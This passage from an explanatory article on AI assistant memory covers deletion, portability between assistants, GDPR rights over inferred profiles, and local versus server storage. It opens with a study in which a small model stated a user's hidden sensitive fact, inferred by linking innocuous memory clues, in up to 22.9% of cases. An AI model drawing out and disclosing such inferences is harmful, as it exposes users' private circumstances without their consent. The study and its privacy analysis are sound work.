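Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, stated the hidden fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases across six memory systems, and in 22.9% when it had the whole history in its context window. A stronger model might make such connections more easily, but it might also be better at leaving them out of its answer.

Yang and colleagues didn't test deletion, but their cases show why it is difficult. If the user deletes a note that says she is in counselling, the date, the code and the directory entry remain, and none of them looks sensitive. Deleting the link between them may be enough. In a separate test, removing the clues that connected the sessions could stop the model from stating the fact, even though it still had access to each part.

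A line that the user deletes may also survive in OpenClaw's saved versions of `MEMORY.md` or in the Git history of a wiki like Karpathy's. OpenClaw's command for forgetting a memory removes the text from the search index and its source entry from the database. Its reset command clears only the data derived from the files and sessions, and leaves the files and sessions in place. A user who ran the reset command by mistake could wrongly believe that she had erased a fact.

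A user can also keep a fact out of the record by rewording a message before sending it. Dash and colleagues trained models to do this, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied sensitive information to the user. The researchers measured usefulness by how close the new message was in meaning to the old one, which doesn't guarantee an equally good answer. Someone who asks about strategies in general may get less personal advice than someone who says she is struggling.

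### Moving the record to another assistant

If a user changes to another company's assistant, she may have to start again with an empty record. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google released in March 2026 for importing memories into Gemini. The user copies a prompt into her old assistant, which writes out what it remembers about her, and she pastes the result into Gemini. The text in Google's demonstration describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. Gaertner objects that software assembled this synthesis from passing remarks over several months, without anyone writing it, and that one click adds it to another company's records.

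The tool makes switching easier, but the new record can only be as complete as the old assistant's answer. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT general questions about what it remembered, its answers revealed 31.3% of the details, less than half of what its answers to specific questions revealed. Google's prompt may do better, but the user can't easily tell what is missing. The summary also leaves out the conversations behind each statement, so nothing in it would show Gemini that "User likes Nirvana" was a guess. The old assistant's company keeps its copy until the user deletes it.

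Memories stored in plain files transfer more completely between assistants. OpenClaw can import the memory files of Claude Code, Hermes Agent and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. It puts them in a separate folder that it can search, rather than merging them into `MEMORY.md`. The original files stay where they were, so a user who later wants to delete a fact has to delete it from both copies.

### Legal rights over an inferred profile

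The GDPR covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, whether or not she supplied it, so it also covers a profile that a model inferred from her conversations. California's privacy law explicitly covers inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone's preferences or characteristics.

People protected by the GDPR can ask a company to give them a copy of their data, correct errors in it and, in many circumstances, delete it. The right to correction is easier to use on a fact, such as "has two children", than on a judgement, such as "values brevity", which a user may struggle to prove wrong. She may do better to ask the company to delete a judgement she disputes.

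The right to move data to another company is narrower, because it covers only data that the person provided. A user could probably take her messages but perhaps not the profile that a model derived from them, though the profile would save her the most time.

Notes are probably easier for companies to erase than information in a model's weights. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, which warned that a company might have to retrain or delete a trained model to correct or erase data in it. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose everything they store about a user that can influence the assistant, and to ensure that deleted information no longer appears in answers or emails.

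Data-protection rules work badly for shared accounts. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* points out that Saudi Arabia's data-protection law, which broadly follows international standards, is written as if each account belonged to one person. If the owner of a shared account asks for a copy of her data, she may also receive her flatmate's questions about his health.

### The user's computer or the company's servers

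Supporters of local files value being able to check everything themselves. An OpenClaw user can read each file, search for a name, delete a line and confirm that it's gone. She can back up the files or use them with another assistant, and the notes don't disappear if a company closes her account. A ChatGPT user can't inspect OpenAI's servers, so she has to trust that deletion worked.

The argument for keeping the record on a company's servers is that most people aren't good at protecting their own computers. A company can employ security staff, watch for break-ins and restore a user's record after someone steals her laptop. She can also use the same record on all her devices. On a personal computer, any program that can edit the notes can influence the assistant. OpenClaw's designers accept this risk, and their software lets changes made by hand qualify for promotion without further checks.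 But a company holds many people's records, so one break-in could expose far more of them, and the company may want to use the data for other purposes, such as advertising.

Local files are also not fully private if the assistant uses a model on a company's servers, because the software sends `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md` there whenever it loads them. According to OpenClaw's documentation, users who want to keep the extraction of memories on their own computer need a local model and local fallback models. Without a local model, the main benefit of local files is that users can control what the assistant remembers.

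That control is probably worth having for a programmer who is comfortable with text files, especially if she keeps medical and financial details out of them. Someone who would never open the folder gains little from it and is probably better off with a company that shows all its notes and deletes them on request. In the 2026 audit, Claude came closer to this than ChatGPT did.
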